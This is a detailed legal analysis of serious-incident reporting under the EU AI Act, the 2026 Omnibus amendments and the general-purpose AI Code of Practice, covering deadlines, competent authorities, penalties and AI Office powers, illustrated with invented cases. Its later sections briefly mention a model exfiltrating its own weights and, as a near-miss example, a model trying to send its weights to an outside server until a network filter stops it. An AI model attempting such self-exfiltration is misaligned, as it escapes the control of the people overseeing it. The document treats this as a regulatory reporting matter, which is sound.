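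For medical devices, the exception depends on the product, not on who provides it. If an AI tool misses skin cancers mainly in patients with dark skin, this may infringe a law against discrimination. If so, the provider would have to report the infringement under the AI Act, in addition to any report under medical device law. The Commission planned to give an example of this kind of report, but the draft has only a bracketed ellipsis in its place.

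### Machinery and other products

Article 73(9) applies only to the uses in Annex III, so makers of lifts or toys cannot rely on it. The European Commission acknowledges that these makers may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and their product law, and promises to explain later how the two interact.

The Omnibus doesn't solve this problem, although the European Union says it is partly meant to reduce duplicate duties. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit AI Act obligations where product law already offers equivalent protection. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 73, so the duplicate reports will stay unless lawmakers amend the Act again.

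Article 73 does not apply to machinery. The Commission's 2025 draft names machinery among the products that the article covers, but the Omnibus has since moved it to Section B of Annex I, which also covers cars and aircraft. Products in that section are exempt from Article 73. If an AI safety component in an industrial robot fails and the robot crushes a worker's hand, the manufacturer's reporting duty will come from the Machinery Regulation.

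That duty does not exist yet. The Commission's new rules for machinery are due by the day the high-risk rules start to apply to other Annex I products, so the Commission can avoid a gap by meeting that deadline.

The instruction to the Commission, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lets the Commission copy the time limits of two, 10 and 15 days or choose others that serve the same purpose. The Commission has to put the reporting duty in a list of health and safety requirements for machines, which is an awkward place for an obligation that arises after sale. It is also unclear whether reports about machines will reach the authorities that collect other AI incident reports.

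### A hiring tool in three countries

An invented case shows how the deadlines work. A company in Munich launches a hiring tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules for Annex III uses have started to apply. It builds the tool on another company's language model, so its reports go to national authorities rather than the AI Office. Employers in France, Belgium and Spain use the tool. In August 2028, a faulty update causes the tool to give very low scores to applicants with North African names.

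On Monday 4 September, a large French retailer notices that the tool has rejected almost all such applicants since the update, several hundred people. It informs the Munich company and the French authority on Tuesday 5 September. If the problem affects only France, the company must report it within 15 days of that date, by Wednesday 20 September at the latest.

The company may have to report sooner. On Friday 8 September, its engineers run the French applications through the old and new versions and find that the update probably caused the rejections. This establishes a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, so the company must report to the French authority immediately. It must also inform that authority before changing the faulty version in a way that could affect the inquiry. If the report arrives the same day, the authority has until 15 September to take any measures.

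On Tuesday 12 September, the company checks its other customers and finds the same pattern in Belgium and Spain. The incident is now a widespread infringement, so the company has two days to report it, and the deadline moves from 20 September to the end of Thursday 14 September. The Belgian and Spanish authorities must receive their reports by then. The French authority should receive an update, or a first report if the company has not yet reported there.

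Three authorities therefore receive a report. The German authority does not, even though the company is German, because the tool harmed nobody in Germany. The European Commission says that a provider who doesn't know exactly where an incident occurred should use the deployer's place of business. This suggests that the place of use matters, although "occurred" could also be read to mean where the software was running, perhaps on a server in Frankfurt.

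A small change in the facts can alter the deadline:

| Where the tool rejected applicants | Outer limit | Authorities that receive a report |
|---|---|---|
| France only | 15 days | 1 |
| Germany and France | 15 days | 2 |
| France and Belgium | Probably 2 days | 2 |
| France, Belgium and Spain | 2 days | 3 |

Harm in Germany and France isn't a widespread infringement, because Germany is the provider's own country and doesn't count towards the two countries required. Harm in France and Belgium probably is one, even if the number of victims is the same.

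The "probably" is needed because the definition also excludes the country where the unlawful act "took place". If the act is the faulty update, it took place in Germany, and both France and Belgium count. If it is each employer's rejection of an applicant, it took place in France and Belgium. The Commission wants "act or omission" read widely enough to include anything causally related to the system, which supports treating the update as the relevant act. With Spain added, the company meets the alternative test of similar infringements in three countries, again assuming that the infringement is the provider's and not each employer's.

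The start of the two-day period is also open to argument. By Friday 8 September, the company knew that the update was probably at fault and that customers in all three countries had installed it. An infringement can be widespread if it is merely *likely* to harm people in other countries, and the French rejections were already a serious incident. An authority could therefore argue that the period began that Friday and ended on Tuesday 12 September, the day the company confirmed the wider problem. The safest course would have been to warn all three authorities as soon as the engineers identified the update.

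### Penalties for not reporting

For most providers, national law sets the penalty for breaching Article 73. Article 99(1) requires each member state to lay down "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for any infringement of the AI Act. Article 99(4) also sets a maximum fine for breaches of certain provisions, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 73 is not on the list of those provisions in Osborne Clarke's text.

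Article 26 requires deployers to pass on news of an incident. An employer who fails to tell the provider risks a fine under the Act of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but there is no equivalent EU figure for a provider who hides the same incident from the authority.

An authority might still be able to impose the larger fine through Article 16, which is on the list. Article 16 obliges providers to have a quality management system, and Article 17 requires that system to include procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedures is exposed to the larger fine. Article 16 is harder to apply to a provider that has good procedures but reports late once.

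The AI Office has a clearer power over the systems it supervises. Under the new Article 75c(4), it can apply the €15 million or 3% maximum to a breach of any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4). If the Munich company had built the hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, failing to report would clearly have exposed it to that fine. Because it used another company's model, any penalty depends on the laws of France, Belgium and Spain, which may each set a different one for the same failure to report. Each authority considering a fine must take into account any that the others have already imposed for the same infringement.

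Article 99(5) sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only when a company supplies it in reply to a request. The provider's first report is not a reply, so a false statement in it would fall under national law. If the authority asks follow-up questions and the company repeats the statement, the EU maximum applies. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the cap on both kinds of fine is the lower of the two amounts.

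Providers also have a reason to report an incident that reveals their own mistakes. When authorities decide on a fine, Article 99(7) requires them to consider how they learned of the infringement, including whether the company told them, and how well it cooperated. A company that reports a biased hiring tool may still be fined, but it has a better case for a smaller fine than a company whose customers or rejected applicants went to the authority first.

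## Which authority receives a report

Many countries have more than one market surveillance authority that could receive a provider's report. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, takes its figure from the initial list that member states notified to the European Commission. That list probably includes bodies that check every kind of product, because most member states hadn't finished choosing their AI authorities by mid-2026. National plans for the AI Act name far fewer: one authority in Cyprus, ten in the Netherlands and 15 in Ireland. A company that sells across the EU still has to find the right authority in up to 27 countries.

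### What the AI Act prescribes

Article 70 lets each member state decide how many market surveillance authorities to have. The single point of contact isn't necessarily the right place to send an incident report. *Single Point of Contact*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for energy and telecoms, describes the role as the central contact for the AI Office and for authorities in other countries.

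Article 74 limits the choice of authority in four fields:

- **Products in Annex I, Section A, such as lifts and toys:** the regulator that already checks that kind of product.
- **Financial services:** the financial supervisor, for systems that banks, insurers and similar firms sell or use in direct connection with those services.
- **Law enforcement, border control, justice and elections:** the data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.
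- **EU institutions:** the European Data Protection Supervisor, which already oversees how they handle personal data. The Court of Justice is exempt when it acts as a court.

A member state may choose a different authority for products and finance if it ensures coordination. For medical devices, Article 73(10) lets each member state choose the authority that receives the few reports still due under the AI Act.

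The authority that receives a report can depend on who uses the system and for what. If a bank uses a software firm's credit scoring model and the model discriminates, the report goes to the financial supervisor. If the bank's hiring tool discriminates, the report goes to the general AI authority, because hiring is not a financial service.

It isn't always clear which firms count as financial institutions. Ireland asked for a definition in February 2026 (Council of the EU, *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026), but the Omnibus did not add one. Germany's new law lists 25 kinds of firm for this purpose, from banks to crowdfunding platforms.

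### How many member states are ready

The Future of Life Institute keeps a country-by-country list of AI authorities. On 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, it counted nine member states that had designated all the authorities they needed: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve more had draft laws, had made announcements or had appointed only one authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed none.

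Germany's law came into force on 29 July, bringing the total to at least ten of the 27 member states. The total may be higher by now, because the lower house of Poland's parliament passed a bill in June and Greece expected a draft law that month.

The count is slightly too strict for incident reporting because it includes only countries that have also named a notifying authority. Notifying authorities oversee the organisations that assess products before sale and do not receive incident reports. Spain counts as incomplete, although its AI agency is already a market surveillance authority.

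The count may be wrong to include Denmark. The Institute relies on a Danish law from 2025, but Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report from 6 August. Both sources could be right if the 2025 law does not cover the rules that began to apply in August 2026.

The European Commission's list of contact points, on its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, does not reliably show which countries can receive reports. In March it still included only eight contact points, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted. It included Latvia, which had not yet designated the 12 to 14 authorities that a government report proposed, but left out Finland, whose law had been in force since January.

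Germany suggested either postponing the deadline for setting up national supervision or having the Commission wait before acting against late countries, and Ireland asked for further consideration of the idea. The Omnibus left the deadline at 2 August 2025, so the Commission may open infringement procedures against countries that missed it.

The delays have probably done little harm to incident reporting so far, because compulsory reports can clearly come only from trials, and a company must submit its trial plan to the market surveillance authority before starting. The delays will matter much more from December 2027.

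### One authority or many

Countries have taken quite different approaches:

| Country | Market surveillance authorities | Single point of contact | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | The same | Designated |
| Spain | AI Supervisory Agency, with sector authorities | AI Supervisory Agency | Agency exists; national law still a draft |
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur by default, with several others | Bundesnetzagentur | Law in force since 29 July |
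| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Designated; a National AI Office was due to take over as contact point by August |
| France | Existing regulators | Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control | Legislative proposal |

Poland plans to create a new body, the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence, rather than extend the powers of an existing one. The commission would inspect companies and impose penalties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

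Ireland has gone furthest towards a dispersed model. When the government announced its 15 authorities in September 2025, it presented Ireland as one of the few member states fully ready to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025). This model is convenient for a maker of medical devices, which may already know its sector's regulator, but less so for a software firm whose product many sectors use.

Germany looks centralised but is only partly so. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) calls the approach "hybrid" and argues that it gives supervision to whoever has the most relevant expertise, while companies keep the contacts they know. The text of the law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible unless another rule applies. There are several such rules:

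- Product regulators, some of them at state level, supervise AI in the products they already check.
- BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises AI that the firms under its supervision use for financial services.
- A special chamber supervises AI for police, border, justice and election uses. It must act independently, but its three members are the Bundesnetzagentur's own president and vice-presidents.
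- Authorities of the federal states supervise AI that state bodies use, and media companies' use of AI for journalism and advertising.

A hiring tool used by a private company and a Bavarian ministry, both in Munich, would thus come under two authorities. If a faulty update made it discriminate against applicants to both, the provider would have to report to both the Bundesnetzagentur and the Bavarian authority.

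The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur a central office for complaints, which it must forward to the responsible authority, but creates no equivalent office for companies' incident reports. The Bundesnetzagentur must also pass on submissions from the public, so an incident report sent there by mistake would probably reach the right authority, but the law does not specify whether it would count as on time.

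Germany does not seem to have published a form for providers yet. The law requires the Bundesnetzagentur to supply electronic forms, but these are for authorities that have to report to the Commission and other EU bodies.

### The AI Office as sole supervisor

For some AI systems, the Omnibus replaced all these national authorities with one. Under the amended Article 75(1), available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online legal database, the AI Office is "exclusively competent" to supervise two groups of systems:

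- **Systems built on a company's own model:** the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on.
- **AI in the largest online services:** the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, or is one itself. The Commission gives services this status under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

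The old Article 75 covered only AI systems that came from the same provider as their underlying model. It gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over them, but did not make those powers exclusive or mention incident reports.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers the providers of these systems. It covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If a shop uses a chatbot company's hiring tool, national authorities supervise the shop and the AI Office supervises the chatbot company.

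### The exceptions

Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even if one company made both the system and the model:

- systems related to products in Annex I, such as medical devices and cars
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that manage water or electricity supplies
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
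- systems for the administration of justice

The cross-reference in the third exception is probably a drafting mistake. Article 74(6) is about financial supervision, so it would hardly ever cover a system developed by a police force, and the exception for police and border authorities would almost never apply. It makes more sense to apply the condition only to financial institutions, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), a short summary of the changes, does.

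Even on that reading, the exception is narrow, because it depends on who *provides* the system. Suppose a chatbot company uses its own model to build a tool that assesses the reliability of evidence, and sells the tool to the police. The police use the tool but do not provide it, so as the exception is worded, the AI Office supervises the company. Article 74(8) would otherwise have given this task to a data protection authority or an equally independent body. The exception for justice depends instead on how the system is used, so it covers a tool that a court buys.

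The exceptions also apply only to systems built on a company's own model. If a bank's credit scoring system is part of a very large shopping platform, Article 75 points to the AI Office and Article 74(6) points to the financial supervisor. The word "exclusively" favours the AI Office, but recital 31 explains the exceptions by the need to respect specialist supervision, which would favour the financial supervisor.

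EU institutions are missing from the list of exceptions, but the same recital leaves them with the European Data Protection Supervisor.

### Do incident reports go to the AI Office?

The new Article 75(1a) requires providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision to report any serious incident to the AI Office, "by way of derogation from Article 73". The deadlines, the duty to investigate and the limited reporting for companies with equivalent duties elsewhere still apply. These providers no longer have to report in each country where the incident occurred, so they send one report instead of several. Guidance from before July 2026 under which every report on a high-risk system goes to a national authority is out of date on this point.

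The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Article 75(1a) doesn't require the Office to inform the country where people were harmed.

An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. The AI Office may supervise it, but Article 75(1a) does not require its provider to report incidents. Any such duty would come from the separate rules on systemic-risk models.

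In two situations, the text is unclear about who receives a report. The more pressing is testing in real-world conditions, because those reports may already be due. Article 60(7) expressly requires them to go to the national authority, but it also refers to Article 73, and Article 75(1a) departs from Article 73. Until this is settled, a company testing its own high-risk system, built on its own model, should report to both the national authority and the AI Office.

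If a deployer can't reach the provider, it has to report the incident itself. The national authority is the more natural recipient in that case, because Article 75(1a) mentions only providers and the AI Office does not supervise independent deployers.

### Who receives what

The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy. The national authorities in the first five rows are those of the country where the incident occurred. The rules in the rows on the AI Office take priority over those in the first five.

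| Type of system or model | Who receives the provider's report | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as hiring and education | General AI authority | Articles 70(1) and 73(1) |
| Lifts, toys and most other products in Annex I, Section A | Existing product regulator, unless the country chose another body | Articles 73(1) and 74(3) |
| Medical devices (infringements of fundamental rights only) | Authority that the country chose for this purpose | Article 73(10) |
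| Systems that financial institutions provide or use for financial services | Financial supervisor, unless the country chose another body | Articles 73(1), 74(6) and 74(7) |
| Police, border, justice and election uses | Data protection authority or an equally independent body | Articles 73(1) and 74(8) |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor | Articles 3(48) and 74(9) |
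| High-risk systems built on the same company's or group's model, apart from the exceptions | AI Office | Article 75(1)(a) and (1a) |
| High-risk systems in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office | Article 75(1)(b) and (1a) |
| Systemic-risk models | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Article 55(1)(c) |
| Machinery, cars, aircraft and other products in Annex I, Section B | Nobody under Article 73 | Article 2(2) |

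### The same hiring assistant from two companies

Suppose an American company makes a popular chatbot and the model behind it, and has its EU legal representative in Dublin. In 2028 it starts selling a hiring assistant built on that model. After an update, the assistant unlawfully rejects older applicants at private employers in Germany and Spain.

Hiring is a high-risk use and none of the exceptions covers it, so the company sends one report, to the AI Office. The AI Office passes the information to Ireland, where nobody was harmed. The Act refers to that country's market surveillance authority in the singular, although Ireland has 15. The German and Spanish authorities may still hear about the incident from the employers, which have their own duty to inform them.

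Now suppose that a firm in Vienna, unrelated to the American company, builds the same assistant on that company's model, and the applicants suffer the same harm. The Viennese firm has to send one report to the Bundesnetzagentur, which supervises AI in the management of workers, and another to the authority in Spain. It does not report to the AI Office, but the American company might separately have to send the AI Office a report about its model.

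If the American company bought the Viennese firm, the two would belong to the same group and later reports would go to the AI Office, even if the software stayed the same. Reports could also go to the AI Office if a firm retrained someone else's model heavily enough to become the provider of the new version. Article 75 does not address an assistant that uses the company's own model for some tasks and a rival's for others.

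These differences make it harder to compare incidents. A fault in one model could lead to reports to the European Commission about the model developer's own products, and to national authorities in many countries about other companies' products that use the model.

### Why lawmakers moved supervision to Brussels

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the Commission's proposal on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission already had sole responsibility for general-purpose models, and recital 31 of the preamble argues that supervision would be more coherent and effective if the Commission also supervised the systems built on them. Recital 32 makes a similar argument about very large platforms, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act, and adds that their reach could lead to "complex and large societal harms".

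The argument about models is convincing for incidents. When a chatbot company's hiring assistant discriminates, the cause may be in the assistant or in the model underneath. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about the model has to ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it. A single supervisor can examine both the assistant and the model from the start. Central supervision also ensures that someone can receive the report while several countries have no authority.

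There are also good arguments for keeping national authorities responsible. They are closer to the people harmed and more likely to know the local language and employment law. Under Recital 31, they should stay responsible for some systems, especially where specialist supervisors exist, and the exceptions for finance and infrastructure reflect this.

The AI Office's independence is another concern. Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also makes policy and promotes the European AI industry. The concern is greatest for tools that companies sell to the police, for which the Act otherwise requires an especially independent supervisor.

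Lawmakers recognised that the AI Office might lack staff. The new Article 64(3) entitles it to "adequate resources" but does not override the EU's budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

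A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these providers can ask the AI Office to look into it, but must give detailed reasons. The AI Office then has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't. If the Bundesnetzagentur learned from German employers that the American company's assistant was rejecting older applicants, it could act against the employers at once, but would have to wait for the AI Office to deal with the company.

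## Reports on the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Office also receives incident reports about models themselves, regardless of which products use them. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to submit these reports. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act shows that the provision's wording did not change in 2026.

The duty to keep track of incidents is separate from the duty to report them, so a provider that has never sent a report must still look for incidents and record what it finds.

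The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. This gives a provider more time for a complicated case, but it also makes lateness hard to prove. The Act also doesn't explain when it is "appropriate" to inform a national authority as well as the Commission. Recital 115 mentions both together, without that qualification (*Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, ai-act-law.eu). Only the Commission can enforce Article 55, so a national authority could not punish a breach of it. But the authority might still need the information, for example if it supervises a hiring tool that runs on the model, and in that case the provider should send it a copy of the report.

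The recital also refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". This suggests that a provider should report harm from a model it is still testing, although a recital can only help interpret an article and can't create a duty.

### The Code of Practice

Most of the practical detail comes from *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published that July. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to systemic-risk models, covers serious incidents in Commitment 9. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

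According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that has all the facts on the third day but waits until the fifteenth to report could therefore meet the Code's deadline and still breach the Act.

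### How providers find incidents

Under Measure 9.1, signatories must review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on the model, about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or the authorities.

Signatories must also consider the Code's suggested methods for monitoring a model after release. One is to watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns in how people use the model (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

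These steps partly address the distance between a model's provider and the harm, which may span several companies. A recruitment firm that notices a new bias in its tool after a model update should know whom to tell, but the Code doesn't oblige it to tell anyone, because the Code binds only the model providers that signed it. Public sources matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, because the provider can't see what people do with those copies.

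### Deadlines

Under Measure 9.3, the time limit for the first report depends on the type of incident. Three of the four limits match those in Article 73.

| | Code of Practice (models) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | No separate limit | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate limit |
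| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; other infringements of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |
| When the time starts | When the provider learns that its model was involved | When the provider learns of the incident |
| Updates | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | No fixed interval |
| Final report | Within 60 days of the incident being resolved | No deadline |

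Suppose a newspaper reports that a man died after following a chatbot's medical advice. The company whose model runs the chatbot reads the article on 1 June but learns only on 20 June that the chatbot used its model. Under the Code, the 10 days start on 20 June. This is fair to a company that could not have known earlier, but it gives companies less reason to find out quickly. Once the company knows that its model was involved, it does not need proof that the model caused the death, as long as it suspects this with reasonable likelihood.

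The Code sets no separate deadline for widespread infringements. If a model update makes a hiring tool discriminate in several countries, the tool's provider has two days to tell the national authorities, while the model's provider has 15 days to tell the AI Office. The national authorities could hear about the problem almost two weeks before the AI Office, which supervises the model.

A company that builds a high-risk system on its own systemic-risk model may have to send the AI Office two reports on the same event, one about the system and one about the model. The Act does not specify whether a single report would be enough.

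The limits are probably in calendar days, because the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. They apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code does not define. The provider may cover several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period, but it must meet the deadline for the first incident.

A hypothetical theft shows how the stages fit together. On Monday 1 March 2027, a provider's security team discovers that an intruder has copied its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model.

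| Date | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2027 | Sends the first report, on the last permitted day |
| 3 April 2027 | Sends an update, on the last permitted day |
| 20 April 2027 | Finishes closing the security gap and dealing with the new risks |
| 19 June 2027 | Sends the final report, on the last permitted day |
| June 2032 | May discard the records it wrote in June 2027, unless another EU law requires it to keep them |

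The Code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A theft of model weights may therefore count as resolved while the thief still has them. The provider decides when an incident is resolved, which starts the 60-day period for its final report. Until then it has to keep sending updates, which gives it some reason not to leave a case open indefinitely.

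Companies must keep records for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. This lets the AI Office compare a new incident with earlier ones, even if the company has since retired the model.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study released on 28 October, gives detailed advice on interpreting Commitment 8 of the Code, which deals with who inside a company manages systemic risks, including the response to serious incidents. The study covers only the three measures of Commitment 8, so it does not settle what Commitment 9 means by "resolved" or "exceptional circumstances".

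### Cybersecurity breaches

The five-day limit applies to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The provider must report the breach if its model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly, or if the provider suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did.

Exfiltration means taking data out of secure storage. The Code's glossary covers both a model copying itself out and an "unauthorised actor" taking the weights, so theft by a hacker or a disloyal employee counts. The term hardly applies to open-weight models, since their providers have already published the weights.

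The Code does not specify whether "cyberattacks" means attacks on the provider or attacks carried out with the model. The requirement that the model's involvement led to the breach fits the second meaning better. It does not fit a theft of weights well, because the model is then what is stolen, but the express mention of exfiltration shows that such theft was meant to be included.

This category is harder to reconcile with the AI Act. Article 3(49), which defines "serious incident", does not list cybersecurity breaches among its four kinds of harm, and the Code's glossary gives priority to the definitions in Article 3. On a strict reading, a theft of model weights is reportable only once it has led to one of the four harms. The five-day limit would then do little more than shorten the 15-day limit in some cases.

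The drafters more likely meant signatories to report a serious breach even if it had not yet led to further harm. That rule is also more useful, because a report made after stolen weights have helped someone cause a disaster comes too late to be an early warning. But a voluntary code can't widen a legal duty. If a signatory didn't report a theft, it would break its commitment under the Code, but the Commission might struggle to prove a breach of Article 55.

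### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists the information that signatories must record and report to the best of their knowledge. The first report covers:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's part in the incident
- what the provider has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

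Later reports add a root cause analysis, which includes the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The provider must also describe related patterns it has found since the model's release.

If the provider doesn't know something yet, it has to say so in its report. The level of detail depends on how severe the incident was. A Commission spokesperson said a company has to be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures it plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

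The list would give the AI Office a better account of what went wrong inside the model than national authorities would get from the draft form for high-risk systems. It is weaker on where the harm happened, because it does not expressly include the country, the AI system that ran on the model or that system's number in the EU database. The draft form for high-risk systems has no field for the underlying model, so the AI Office could hold a report that names only a faulty model while the Spanish authority holds one that names only the hiring tool built on it. Someone would have to work out from the descriptions that both reports concern the same event.

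### The Commission's template

The fields of the Commission's November 2025 template for these reports follow the information required under Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, remarks that one would expect the form to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, like the one in the draft form for high-risk systems. The form has no such field, so the AI Office has to work out from the dates and contents whether a document replaces an earlier one, which becomes harder if a provider has several incidents open at once.

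act legal also describes the Commission's reasons for wanting providers to collect information before anything goes wrong. The early signs of an incident are often scattered across a company, and the company can easily lose or overwrite them before it learns of the harm. Logs of conversations with a model are an obvious example. If a provider deletes them after 30 days and learns of a death after 40, it can no longer explain which outputs contributed.

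The Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a recital in the Code contains the same assurance. Hennis reads the recital as an answer to companies' incentive to argue that a doubtful case falls below the threshold. The assurance should encourage cautious companies to report, but it doesn't give them immunity. The Commission can still use the facts in a report to show that the provider failed to control a systemic risk, and can fine the provider for that failure.

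The rules on fines do little to reinforce the assurance. Unlike Article 99(7) on high-risk systems, Article 101 does not list a company's own report of an infringement as a factor in setting the fine. The Commission must consider commitments under a code of practice and act proportionately, so it could reduce the fine for an honest report, but a company can't count on this.

### How to submit a report

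Neither the Act nor the Code prescribes a channel for incident reports. The template comes as a PDF and a Word file, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). These formats suggest that providers fill in the template and send it. The European Commission's page on general-purpose models gives an email address for companies that need to notify the Commission that they have a systemic-risk model, but doesn't say whether the address also accepts incident reports.

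The AI Office can specify a secure channel for other confidential documents under the Code. Commitment 9 does not provide for one, even though a report on stolen weights may describe an unfixed security hole. A provider would be wise to agree on a secure method with the AI Office before it has anything to report, since the five-day deadline leaves little time to arrange one.

### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, it would be a near miss if a model tried to send its own weights to an outside server and a network filter stopped it.

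Signatories to the Code don't have to report near misses, because the Code is meant to help providers meet the Act's obligations and Article 55(1)(c) covers only serious incidents. The Code covers near misses mainly under another Article 55 duty, to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

Hennis counts three places where the Code uses near misses. A signatory must consider information about them when it identifies risks. It must reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. It may also have to update its Model Report, the document in which it explains a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, because of near misses. Hennis leaves out a fourth use. Under Commitment 9, a provider's report on a serious incident must include any connected patterns, such as data on near misses.

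The AI Office can therefore learn about a near miss, but often late. A company has to update its Model Report only if the event has materially undermined its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. It then has a "reasonable" time to write the update and five business days after internal approval to share it. The company that blocked the transfer of weights might conclude that its safeguards had worked as planned. It would then have nothing to update, although the AI Office would surely want to know that the model had attempted the transfer.

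A near miss at a competitor can also count, because the Code includes events involving a similar model. This helps only if the competitor makes the event public or someone else finds out about it.

### Providers that have not signed the Code

Meta is the most prominent developer that did not sign the Code. Article 55 applies to its systemic-risk models as it does to other companies', but the Code's deadlines, four-weekly updates and five-year retention period do not.

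A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta, for example, could write a procedure that allows 20 days to report a death. It would then have to persuade the Commission that 20 days met the requirement to report "without undue delay", even though the Commission had accepted a code with a 10-day limit. The Code's deadlines are therefore likely to influence how the Commission judges companies that never agreed to them.

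As Christoph notes, the Commission's guidelines tell providers that haven't signed the Code to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail, while signatories receive "increased trust".

The Code's deadlines are not legally binding even on signatories, which narrows the difference between them and other providers. If OpenAI reported a death after 12 days, the Commission could fine it only after finding that the delay was undue under Article 55. Missing the Code's 10-day limit would not be enough by itself, but it would be strong evidence, since OpenAI accepted 10 days as workable when it signed the Code.

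### What the AI Office can do after a report

Article 55 has no equivalent of the seven-day deadline for national authorities, so the AI Office could file a report without replying. Its powers, which legally belong to the Commission, are optional:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The information must be necessary to assess compliance, and the request must give a deadline and mention the possible fines |
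| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to the model itself and to source code | The documents are insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risks; the AI Office must consult the AI Board first |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; safeguards also require an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

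If a model's weights were stolen, for example, the Office could first ask the provider for its security records and its assessment of what the thief could do with the model. If the answers were inadequate, the Office could test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If the tests showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the Commission could request stronger safeguards, but a recall would achieve little because the thief would still have a copy.

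The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before demanding access to a model or requesting measures. If the provider offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is probably the quickest way to get a fault repaired, but its value depends on how specific the provider's promises are.

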